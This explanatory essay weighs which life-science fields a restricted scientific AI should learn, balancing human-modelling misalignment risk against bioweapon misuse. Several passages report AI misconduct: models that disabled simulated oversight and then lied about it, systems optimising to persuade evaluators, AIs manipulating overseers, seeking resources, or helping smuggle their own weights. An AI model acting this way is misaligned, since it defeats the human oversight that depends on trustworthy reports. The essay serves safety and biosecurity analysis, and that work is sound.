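# Choosing which life sciences an AI may learn: knowledge of human minds against biological weapons risk

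## Two reasons to limit what a scientific AI learns

A restricted scientific AI is an AI that its developers train only on, or confine to, certain scientific fields. Suppose a company wants to build one for the life sciences and has data from ten fields: virology, microbiology, protein engineering, immunology, genetics, plant biology, ecology, epidemiology, neuroscience and psychiatry. Each field it adds makes the model useful to more researchers, but some fields also teach the model things that could do serious damage. The company has to say which fields it will leave out and why.

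Some developers already make a small version of this choice. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu says that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess and leave viral data out of training. US policy on high-risk life-science research, which the White House revised in July 2026, mostly concerns a later stage than the choice of training data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the policy applies to AI when researchers plan to create or modify a biological agent that came out of computer work and meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain of function.

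Leaving fields out may reduce an AI's usefulness less than it first appears. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a system working on a scientific problem mainly needs to understand the direct scientific context, and can do without comprehensive knowledge of politics or vegetables. That seems right for one problem at a time, but less clearly so for a model that has to serve a whole research institute, where problems cross fields. A team testing a drug for depression, for example, needs chemistry but also some way to tell whether patients feel better.

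### Misalignment and misuse

The company could drop a field for fear of misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, or of misuse, where people do harm with a system that works as intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, distinguishes the two by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment it is the AI system. The paper's example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

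*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an AI system can become misaligned without anyone intending it. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The first experiment is more worrying for anyone choosing training data, because the systems got better at persuading people.

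The same report lists three conditions for a misaligned system to escape human control. It must have the necessary capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The capabilities include deception, persuasion and theory of mind, which is the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning. All three draw on a human model, meaning whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. Researchers have already observed crude deception in laboratories. When told to achieve a goal at all costs, some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so.

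Choosing which fields an AI trains on mainly affects its capabilities. Leaving out psychiatry does not improve a system's aims. At best, it makes a system with bad aims worse at using people to get what it wants. It also does not limit the capabilities on the report's list that depend less on psychology, such as copying itself to new computers.

The same model can be harmless in a vaccine laboratory and dangerous in the hands of someone planning an attack. Alignment alone does not prevent misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* about future systems that outperform humans at virtually all intellectual work. People must be able to steer a system to carry out a deliberate plan with it, so work that removes the danger of an AI takeover may also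 enable the AI's operators to take over. *Misalignment or misuse?* accepts that some alignment methods could in principle reduce one risk without raising the other, but argues that many current techniques plausibly do make catastrophic misuse easier.

The two risks can combine. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. But the distinction holds for most purposes, so the company can assess a field's misalignment risk by asking what it would teach the system about people, and its misuse risk by asking what it would let a person do.

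In biology the answer to the second question is rarely all good or all bad. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model able to design therapeutic antibodies against a virus could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, describes the same tension in a report from the US National Academies. AI models help design drugs and other medical countermeasures, but people could also use biological tools of this kind to cause harm. A company that leaves a field out of what its AI learns in order to stop attackers therefore also makes the AI less useful to doctors.

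### What kind of model, and what kind of limit

"Science model" can mean either a biological model or a general language model that has learned biology. A biological model is an AI model trained on sequences, structures or other biological measurements, and not mainly on human text. Evo 2, for instance, was trained on genomes. A general language model learns biology from papers, textbooks and web pages, along with the other human writing in its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separates the risks of language models, which can supply dual-use information and act as laboratory assistants, from those of biological design tools.

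*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes the leading general models as having extensive knowledge of molecular biology, virology and bioengineering. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The study tested o3's advice, so it does not show that a novice using o3 could carry out the work. The report also notes that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and practical skill as significant barriers.

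What a restriction can achieve depends on the kind of model the company builds. If the company starts from a general language model, dropping the psychiatry journals will probably do little to weaken its model of human minds, because the novels, arguments and advice columns remain. If it trains a model only on genomes and protein structures, the model will learn very little psychology anyway, so the choice of data matters mostly for misuse. The choice of field affects both risks in intermediate cases, such as a system trained on scientific papers and measurements from selected fields. These cases are becoming harder to avoid because general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools for users, so even a model trained only on biological data may become part of a system with extensive knowledge of people.

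The company also has two ways to impose a limit. One is data exclusion, which means leaving chosen material out of training so that the model does not acquire the ability that depends on it. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model did poorly on prediction tasks about viruses that infect humans.

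Access control lets a model keep an ability but limits who may use it and for what. For example, Google DeepMind offers AlphaProteo, a model that designs new proteins, only to select researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues would also control access to the data that models are trained on, sorting it into five tiers with tighter controls on the riskier ones.

Access control works well against misuse because misuse depends on the user's intentions, and vetting keeps out people with bad ones. It works much less well against misalignment, because a deceptive system would be deceiving the approved users. A developer can also restrict the system's own access to computers and networks, which Shah and colleagues recommend as a second line of defence, but this limits what the AI may touch rather than who may consult it. Data exclusion could in principle help against either risk, but it would withhold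 the knowledge from everybody.

Developers do not seem to restrict access more tightly for more dangerous tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, which found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. So if the company lets an AI learn the field, it should not assume that access will be restricted by default.

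### The STEM AI proposal

One way to make an AI system safer may be to keep it ignorant of people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research organisation, clearly describes this idea in a proposal called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems. They then use transparency tools, methods for inspecting what a neural network is computing, to check that the model's computation concerns only those problems.

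The restriction is meant to keep the AI from forming models of humans. Hubinger draws on *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue, among other things, that people can trust their own checks of a system less if it has learned what people approve of. A STEM AI should be far less able to trick anyone. Hubinger also suggests that a system that models agents, such as humans, is more likely to become an agent itself, so leaving people out of what it learns might make it easier to stop it from developing its own aims.

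Hubinger names protein folding (working out the three-dimensional shape a protein takes), nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses as hoped-for benefits of a scientific AI, and thinks the economic gains from such work could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI. AI has since done well on proteins. Shah and colleagues describe AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure, as having an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. But AlphaFold is a specialised predictor, so its success is only weak evidence that a broad scientific problem-solver could work without learning about people. Cures are a harder case than folding because they eventually involve patients.

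Hubinger is fairly sceptical that the proposal would be safe. He thinks that even if training succeeded perfectly, the best possible solver of STEM problems would probably still have instrumental goals (aims that help with almost any task) that put it at odds with humans. Safety therefore depends on preventing such a system from emerging in practice. The sandbox alone cannot guarantee this, because a model that considers only its permitted problems might solve them by creating other models that consider more. Hubinger sees two possible repairs and leaves open which is right. One is to stop the model from running any optimisation process of its own. The other is to make sure that any such process is myopic, which roughly means that it produces outputs to meet a fixed standard regardless of their consequences. He also warns that a STEM AI might deliver powerful technology without making later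 AI systems any safer, because it could not help with alignment research, which requires thinking about humans.

Hubinger's proposal contrasts STEM with everything else but does not rank the sciences against each other, which is a more basic gap for the company with ten fields. The proposal plainly includes protein folding. Psychiatry is also a science, but a model cannot learn much of it without learning about people.

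On a rival view, this line hardly matters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The paper mentions narrow, specialised knowledge as one way to make an AI less dangerous, but its main plan lets the system learn about people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that a system can predict how agents plan and deceive without being an agent itself, provided that training never rewards it for the effects its predictions have once it is in use. If that works, the fear of misalignment gives little reason to leave out psychiatry. However, the safety proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves, and the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for a key step, separating facts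 from what people merely claim. Until someone builds and tests such a system, withholding knowledge about people remains a reasonable precaution.

### Where the two concerns conflict

A developer who fears a deceptive system would drop psychiatry, which is largely the study of what people believe and how to persuade them, but keep virology, because viral genomes and proteins contain almost nothing about either. A developer who fears a malicious user would instead drop virology, since it might greatly help someone make a biological weapon, and keep psychiatry, which offers little help with that. If both fears are justified, dropping only one field leaves the other risk unaddressed, while dropping both loses much of the medical value that made the project attractive.

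Most research on one of these risks does not address the other. The 2026 Scientist AI paper excludes misuse by humans from its scope, and its 2025 predecessor says only that preventing misuse will take further measures. Bloomfield and colleagues classify pathogen data by what it could enable a model to do, but don't consider what the data would reveal about people. Shah and colleagues cover both risks but give each its own set of defences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung weigh one risk against the other, but they do this to compare alignment techniques.

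Comparing whole fields therefore requires combining both literatures, which divide knowledge differently. Writers on human models discuss tasks and how much a system's knowledge overlaps with human judgement. Biosecurity researchers discuss particular kinds of data, and place most biological data in a tier with no restrictions. Neither group starts with whole fields such as virology or psychiatry, although a developer deciding what to collect may well have to.

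## Ranking fields by how much they reveal about human minds

Before the company can rank its ten fields by how much they would teach an AI about people, it has to decide why that knowledge is dangerous, because the danger determines which facts to count. Facts about what judges approve of matter most if the worry is that an AI will learn to please its judges, while facts about what people value and fear matter too if a faulty AI might hurt them.

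### Why a human model might be dangerous

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, still makes the fullest case for limiting what an AI learns about human minds, and the STEM AI proposal builds on it. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan that looks good after an hour's reading. A human model captures the procedures, so an AI that optimises hard for approval may get it without giving people what they want on reflection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it.

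Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a city that wants an AI to design its mass transit system. The engineers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox on data from an invented city, and then from stranger ones. Each time, the AI returns a reasonable-looking design, with metrics and arguments in its favour. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should trust it with the real city depends on whether it models people. If it knows only about transit, a design that looks good is probably good, because the AI had few other ways to make it look good. If it also knows what engineers find convincing, it may have used that knowledge to make the design look better than it is.

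To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose that one design in ten is good and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the engineers, they wrongly approve 5% of the bad designs, and an approved design has a 67% chance of being good. If the AI knows enough about the engineers to get 60% of the bad designs approved, that chance falls to 14%, even though the engineers check just as carefully.

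The engineers have lost an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant express this loss as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If X is the AI's output and Y is the engineers' judgement, higher mutual information means a less independent audit.

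This can't be quite the right measure, because an AI that reliably produces excellent designs will also match the judgements of competent judges. The worrying part is the overlap that the facts about transit don't explain. Garrabrant later said that he didn't mean mutual information as the actual test, and that the right concept might not exist yet. So the company can't compute scores for virology and psychiatry, and has to use judgement.

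Keeping the AI ignorant of people does not fully protect the audit. When engineers spot a bad design, they will debug the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may be left with a version whose faults they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure towards hidden faults much weaker than the pressure from an AI that is itself optimising for approval.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs applies even if the AI isn't trying to please anybody. Developers could have a sound theory of safe AI and still make a mistake in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather this happened in a system whose knowledge has little to do with human preferences. An AI that pursues puzzle-solving without limit could be a disaster, but in their toy example, a sign error makes an AI pursue the exact opposite of what people want, which could be worse.

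OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019, when a bug flipped the sign of the reward while its researchers were training a language model on human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. Its writing stayed fluent because the bug also flipped the term that governed how far it could drift from ordinary language. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The model could fail this way only because it had learned something about what the raters disliked.

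Manipulation is another risk, because an AI that can predict its operators' mistakes and reactions can more easily hide activity from them, get into systems they believe are secure and talk them into things. Kumar and Garrabrant say that modelling people and manipulating them are very close together in the space of possible designs. This seems too loose as stated, since a program that forecasts hospital admissions predicts human behaviour but would need more than a small change to trick the hospital. Garrabrant gave a better version of the argument two years later.

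*Thoughts on Human Models* raises serious doubts about its own proposal. One is whether an AI that knows nothing about people would be useful. The ability to prove theorems or build things atom by atom does not by itself produce a better future, and somebody would have to specify each task so completely that the AI never needs to guess what they meant. Written specifications usually leave out things people care about. Copying human ways of thinking may also be the best way to do some tasks well.

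The other doubt concerns implicit human models. A transit system is built for people, so even a bare description of the task of designing one reveals something about them. Puzzles also reveal something about whoever designed them.

### Human modelling as a matter of degree

Garrabrant debated these arguments with Rohin Shah, who later became the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, in a conversation published in August 2021. Shah proposed treating human modelling as a scale, say from 0 to 10, rather than a yes-or-no property. He mainly argued that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on where the training feedback comes from. In his view, an AI that learns to do physics will mostly learn physics, even if humans give the feedback, while one that learns to do marketing will learn about people however its developers train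 it.

Ranking fields is useful only if something like this claim is true. If the source of feedback mattered more than the task, the company would gain little by choosing virology over psychiatry and should worry about its training method instead.

Garrabrant argued that how much an AI learns about humans also depends on how it is trained. Developers can reward an AI for its results alone, or they can also judge the reasoning that led to them. In physics the results needn't contain much information about humans, since predictions can be checked against experiments. But if people judge each step, the AI will also learn something about what humans consider good reasoning. Shah agreed, and suggested that judging the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add perhaps 1% in sales or marketing. He said he had made up the ten, and the 1% isn't based on measurement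 either.

Still, if the pattern is even roughly right, human supervision narrows the gaps between fields. Suppose marketing starts with 100 times as much human information as physics, and supervision increases the amount tenfold for physics but only 1% for marketing. Marketing then has only about ten times as much. A company that pays experts to grade its protein model's reasoning would lose part of the advantage of protein engineering, which is that it reveals little about human minds. The company could reward laboratory results alone, but it would then lose one of the better ways to catch a system that is reasoning badly.

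In the conversation, Garrabrant also improved his argument about manipulation, now focusing on which kinds of thinking are too close for an overseer to distinguish. He thought that after twenty years of hard work, researchers might have tools to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. But he had no hope of tools to distinguish an AI modelling humans for legitimate reasons from one modelling them in order to manipulate them. So he wanted to draw the line early and forbid all thinking about humans.

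I find a practical test hidden in this, and it favours the fields at the low end.

Any sign that a protein-engineering model was reasoning about its operators would be a warning, but the company could learn nothing from the same sign in a psychiatry model, because reasoning about people is that model's job.

Both men thought that an approach without human models would probably not work. Shah considered better oversight far more promising and preferred to put the effort there. Garrabrant wanted work on both, because they carry different kinds of risk and he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan. They agreed more on the choice of tasks, since Shah also favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

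### Safety burdens of different weights

In September 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Hubinger wrote the STEM AI proposal, published a more detailed plan in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*. MIRI would prefer to shut down frontier AI development. The plan describes what it would try if it were forced to run a medical AI project, with no competitors and no deadline.

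The proposal treats everything the AI needs to know, and every new level of skill it needs to reach, as a safety burden. Some burdens are larger than others, so the project would look for the set of knowledge and skills that yields a great deal of medicine with the smallest total burden. It would stop at the first warning sign of the kind that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, already showed. MIRI thinks that cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing might conceivably arrive before the project stops, but says it would trust at most five or ten people to run it.

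The note guesses that these subjects make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would:

- computer programming and computer science
- AI research
- human psychology
- predicting individual people
- game theory, for reasoning about conflicts
- decision theory, for reasoning about the AI's own goals and their long-term implications

Pathogen biology is not among the subjects MIRI lists. MIRI says the full list is long, so the omission doesn't mean it considers pathogens harmless. But the omission fits the note's topic, because the listed subjects could help an AI improve itself or outmanoeuvre the people in charge of it, and knowing how a bacterium resists antibiotics doesn't obviously do either.

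Much of the list also has little to do with human minds, so ranking fields by how much they reveal about minds captures only part of what worries MIRI. This matters even for the fields that look safest. Modern protein engineering, for example, relies heavily on machine learning, so a developer who trains an AI on the field's papers, and not just on protein data, will also teach it some AI research.

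MIRI would have a weak AI read biology papers and translate their facts into a special-purpose language. The developers would then train a second AI on the translation and not on any papers, because biology papers mention a larger world and contain enough detail to reveal a lot about the humans who wrote them.

### Subject matter and the traces of authors

Translation could help where a field reveals people through the traces its authors leave, but not where the field is about people. A virology paper may never mention a human thought, but the person who wrote it had rivals to credit and reviewers to satisfy. In psychiatry, the facts describe minds, so they would remain in any translation.

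These traces are surprisingly strong in prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to identify who wrote a text without web access or a list of candidates. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named at least one author for 46% of new papers on language processing and the reviewer for 78% of reviews from Nature-family journals. Both figures exclude texts that a detector labelled as AI-written.

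A model might identify a paper's author just from who works on which topic, so the researchers tested this on 34 papers. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each paper and counted how often it named one of the authors. It did so for 12% of the papers when given five topic keywords, 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text. Most of the identifying information is therefore in the detail and the wording.

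This is mixed news for MIRI's plan. Desai and colleagues found that an AI paraphrase only partially hides a text's author, because clues remain in the content. MIRI's translation would go further than a paraphrase and discard the argument as well as the style. The low score for keywords suggests that removing more of the text hides the author better, but five keywords also leave out nearly all of the science. Someone would have to test a version in between.

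How much a paper reveals about its author also seems to vary by field. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed models only titles and abstracts and asked them to pick the author from five candidates. One model was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Human researchers scored only 11%, which makes them a poor baseline. At the same confidence threshold, the model's shortlist of about two names included the true author for 66% of medical papers and 58% of computer science papers. Gloire and Mitra did not compare virology with psychiatry. They attribute the model's success to how researchers frame problems, although an abstract also carries some of its author's style.

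An AI can also recognise an author without understanding them. Opus 5.5 named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all, so its success depends heavily on having seen an author's work before. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models misjudged authors' ages and that their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. An AI that learned about people only from the style of virology papers would probably be bad at manipulating them.

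Biological measurements reveal less about human minds, and what they do reveal is mostly what researchers chose to study. According to *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design*, public protein databases contain too many sequences from laboratory organisms, pathogens and humans, and too many proteins that are easy to test. *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* shows that models trained on such data rate proteins from certain species as more likely, whatever the protein, largely because the databases contain more sequences from those species.

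The pattern recurs elsewhere. *Automatic Gene Function Prediction in the 2020's* points out that much of the available data on plant gene activity comes from flowering and stress responses, because plant researchers are often interested in them. Research on human genes concentrates on a small subset, and *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* attributes this partly to social factors and partly to the difficulty of studying the rest. More generally, *Critical assessment in the age of AI* notes that decisions about what data to gather involve subjective judgement and are limited by money, technology and ethics.

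From all this, a clever system might work out that somebody collects the data and cares more about humans than about beetles. That is knowledge about people, but it wouldn't help the system much in deceiving an engineer. A strict standard would admit only data that would look the same in a world without humans, such as games that a program plays against itself. No biological database meets that standard, but sequences reveal far less about people than prose does, which is probably enough for the company's purposes.

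### The ten fields in order

The ranking uses more specific versions of some of the company's fields, with bacteriology standing in for microbiology, plant physiology for plant biology and human genomics for genetics. Toxicology replaces ecology because it is closer to drug development. The order, from least to most revealing, is this reference's judgement. It assumes that the AI learns each field from its usual mix of papers and measurements, and it gives more weight to the field's subject matter than to the traces authors leave in their work.

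1. **Protein engineering.** A laboratory can check whether a protein folds or binds without asking for anyone's opinion.
2. **Plant physiology.** People come into it mainly through their choice of which crops and conditions to study.
3. **Virology.** Human behaviour matters to work on how viruses spread, but to little else in the field.
4. **Bacteriology.** Most of it is cells and chemistry, but bacteria from human bodies carry signs of diet, medicine and way of life.
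5. **Immunology.** It studies human bodies closely, and its clinical trials record patients' histories and symptoms.
6. **Toxicology.** Exposure to poisons depends on people's jobs and habits, and some of the substances alter mood and behaviour.
7. **Human genomics.** Large datasets link people's DNA to other facts about them, which can include schooling, smoking and psychiatric diagnoses.
8. **Epidemiology.** Forecasting an outbreak requires predicting whom people meet, where they travel and whether they follow advice.
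9. **Neuroscience.** It explains how brains produce perception, fear, reward and choice.
10. **Psychiatry.** Its main evidence is what people report about their thoughts and feelings, and much of its practice consists of changing these through conversation.

The two ends of this list are much more certain than the middle. Psychiatry almost certainly belongs above protein engineering, but immunology and toxicology could easily swap places. Virology and bacteriology are also close. Bacteriology ranks higher because a large share of its data comes from samples of people's bodies. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (2026) describes a large effort to reconstruct microbial genomes from people of different populations and ages, which still missed much of the diversity across populations and lifestyles. If people's bacteria vary with their lifestyles, an AI can in principle learn something about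 lifestyle from the bacteria.

The relative order of epidemiology and neuroscience is the most debatable. Much of neuroscience concerns ion channels and mice, and those parts alone would rank well below epidemiology. But epidemiology mostly describes groups of people. Knowing how attention and reward work might help an AI mislead a particular engineer, while knowing that a third of a city will ignore a health warning would not help with that.

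The form of the data could matter more than the field, at least for fields in the lower half of the list. A virology model trained on thousands of papers, including their discussions of vaccine hesitancy and government policy, may well learn more about people than an immunology model trained only on measurements of cells. A company that wants to keep a field could still reduce what the AI learns about people by removing the field's prose from the training data.

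### Whether an AI would stay ignorant

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that an AI which learns little about people from its training data will continue to know little about them. MIRI doesn't believe this will last. In its note, MIRI describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world" and argues that an AI cannot keep getting better at medicine without starting to reason about that world. If the AI becomes capable enough, it may develop goals of its own even when trained on a narrow set of facts.

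In 2021, Shah mostly accepted that a science-only system somewhat smarter than humans would struggle to turn on them, because it would have to model them to succeed. But he found the science-only approach more frightening than the supervised one for much smarter systems, because a science-only system might seek more resources. That would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could then learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on the approach forever.

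There is a little evidence on how far reasoning can make up for missing data. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to identify Reddit users from their comments, and varied how much it reasoned first. More reasoning barely changed accuracy for users the model rated as very familiar (88% to 89%), but raised it from 8% to 38% for users it rated as only a little familiar. For completely unfamiliar users, the model named the right user in all five runs for only 0.4% of comments.

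A capable model can get a lot out of slight knowledge, but it still needs some. That is mildly encouraging for the company, though the test understates what a model could infer, because insight into a stranger's character can't reveal their username. An AI trying to fool an engineer may only need to work out that someone with limited time checks its answers, not what that person is called.

A participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that an AI that understands agents in general could attack its overseers without knowing they are human. Garrabrant agreed that general reasoning about agents is scary, though less so than reasoning about humans. He was unsure whether a very capable system could do without general reasoning about agents.

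Keeping an AI ignorant of human minds would not change its aims, even if the ignorance lasted, and the effort could make those aims harder to check. People who guide a system's reasoning reveal information about themselves, but they also gain some control over how it thinks. Without that guidance, developers have to rely on training to find a way of solving problems, which Garrabrant conceded may be alien and difficult to understand. The operators of a protein model trained this way would understand it less well than they'd like, even if it knew almost nothing about them.

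## Ranking fields by how much they could help make a biological weapon

A protein model that knows almost nothing about people could still help someone with bad intentions. So the company also needs to rank its ten fields by biosecurity hazard, which is how much mastery of a field, or access to its data, could help someone deliberately cause large-scale biological harm.

### What makes biological knowledge hazardous

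Unlike a poison, which harms only the people who come into contact with it, an agent that passes from person to person also harms people the attacker never went near. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but this growth is why biosecurity researchers worry much more about agents that spread by themselves.

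The possible scale of an attack is hard to estimate. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes an exercise in which senior leaders worked through a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with the help of AI, with 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. The organisers invented those numbers, so they show what planners want to be ready for, not how likely it is. Past attacks have been far less deadly. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher Steph Batalis, who counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, and the deadliest in modern US history killed five people. That is too few cases to estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

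Hazard also depends on how much expertise the knowledge replaces. Advice that normally takes years in a laboratory to acquire could add much more than a first-year textbook fact that anyone can look up. AI might let more people do what experts can already do, or let experts do things nobody could do before. Transformer links the first mainly to language models and the second to biological design tools. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate risk, yet most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. Both could be right, since the people who gain most may be those with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that such people can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

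### From experiments of concern to the 2026 policy

In 2004 the US National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a pathogen resistance to useful drugs, make it more harmful, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help turn it into a weapon. The report recommended that experts review such work before it went ahead. It did not propose to ban the work or treat whole fields as suspect.

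US rules have kept this focus on outcomes. A 2012 policy on dual-use research applied to federally funded work that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven outcomes. A 2014 policy gave research institutions their own duties, and 2017 guidance covered pathogens that might cause pandemics. A 2024 policy combined all three.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces all of them. Its seven outcomes closely follow the 2012 list:

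- making an agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or vaccination
- creating resistance to treatment or helping an agent escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The policy no longer uses a list of agents. It covers research on any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition of dangerous gain of function. If research might meet the definition, an independent body must confirm that it doesn't before an agency can fund it.

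The new policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, keeps on hold the projects NIH had already flagged until its own requirements are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has called for stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

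A private company could train a model on every virology paper ever written without breaking the policy. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal rules of this kind also generally don't cover privately funded work.

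The seven outcomes are still a decent guide for ranking the fields. Each involves a microbe, an infectious material or a toxin, so a field that studies none of these can contribute only indirectly. Virology is relevant to nearly all seven, immunology to at least two, and psychiatry to none.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues would regulate training data in five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). They define each tier by what they expect an AI model to learn from the data.

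| Tier | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered by the tiers below; no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics survive, cross between species and escape detection |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment |
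| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms |

BDL-0 holds the vast majority of biological data because the four restricted tiers cover only data on viruses that infect eukaryotes. Plant growth measurements, brain scans, human genomes, most protein structures and the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria all fall into BDL-0. The proposal also applies only to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet.

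The tiers cover only part of the hazard the company has to assess. The framework is concerned with pandemics, so it also puts data about dangerous bacteria and toxins in BDL-0, but that doesn't mean such data is harmless. A ranking based only on the tiers would put virology first and provide little information about the other nine fields.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe the tiers as hypotheses that need testing. They assume that a model gains abilities closely related to the information in its data, so it needs sequences from human viruses to predict or generate realistic ones. Early experiments that left viral data out of training support this. Their other main assumption is that the most important data is functional data, which describes what a virus does, such as how well a variant binds to a cell, and not just its genetic sequence. They reason that cells and bodies are so complicated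 and noisy that a model can't easily predict a trait like transmissibility from a genome. However, several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viral variants will do. If larger models can generalise in this way, restricting functional data will achieve less, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the tiers.

Another worry is that the tiers could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines this risk for the version of the proposal published in *Science*. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that researchers can share data in real time. This exemption is sensible for the third month of a pandemic, but in the first week, when nobody yet knows whether an outbreak is significant, it depends on how quickly an official decides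 that the outbreak qualifies.

### What AI can already help people do

o3 beat most virologists at troubleshooting on the Virology Capabilities Test, which dates from spring 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, designed the questions to be hard even for virologists with internet access. The result surprised the designers because they meant the questions to probe tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice. Jasper Götting, one of the designers, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to hold all the separate pieces in their heads; a language model can hold them without that experience.

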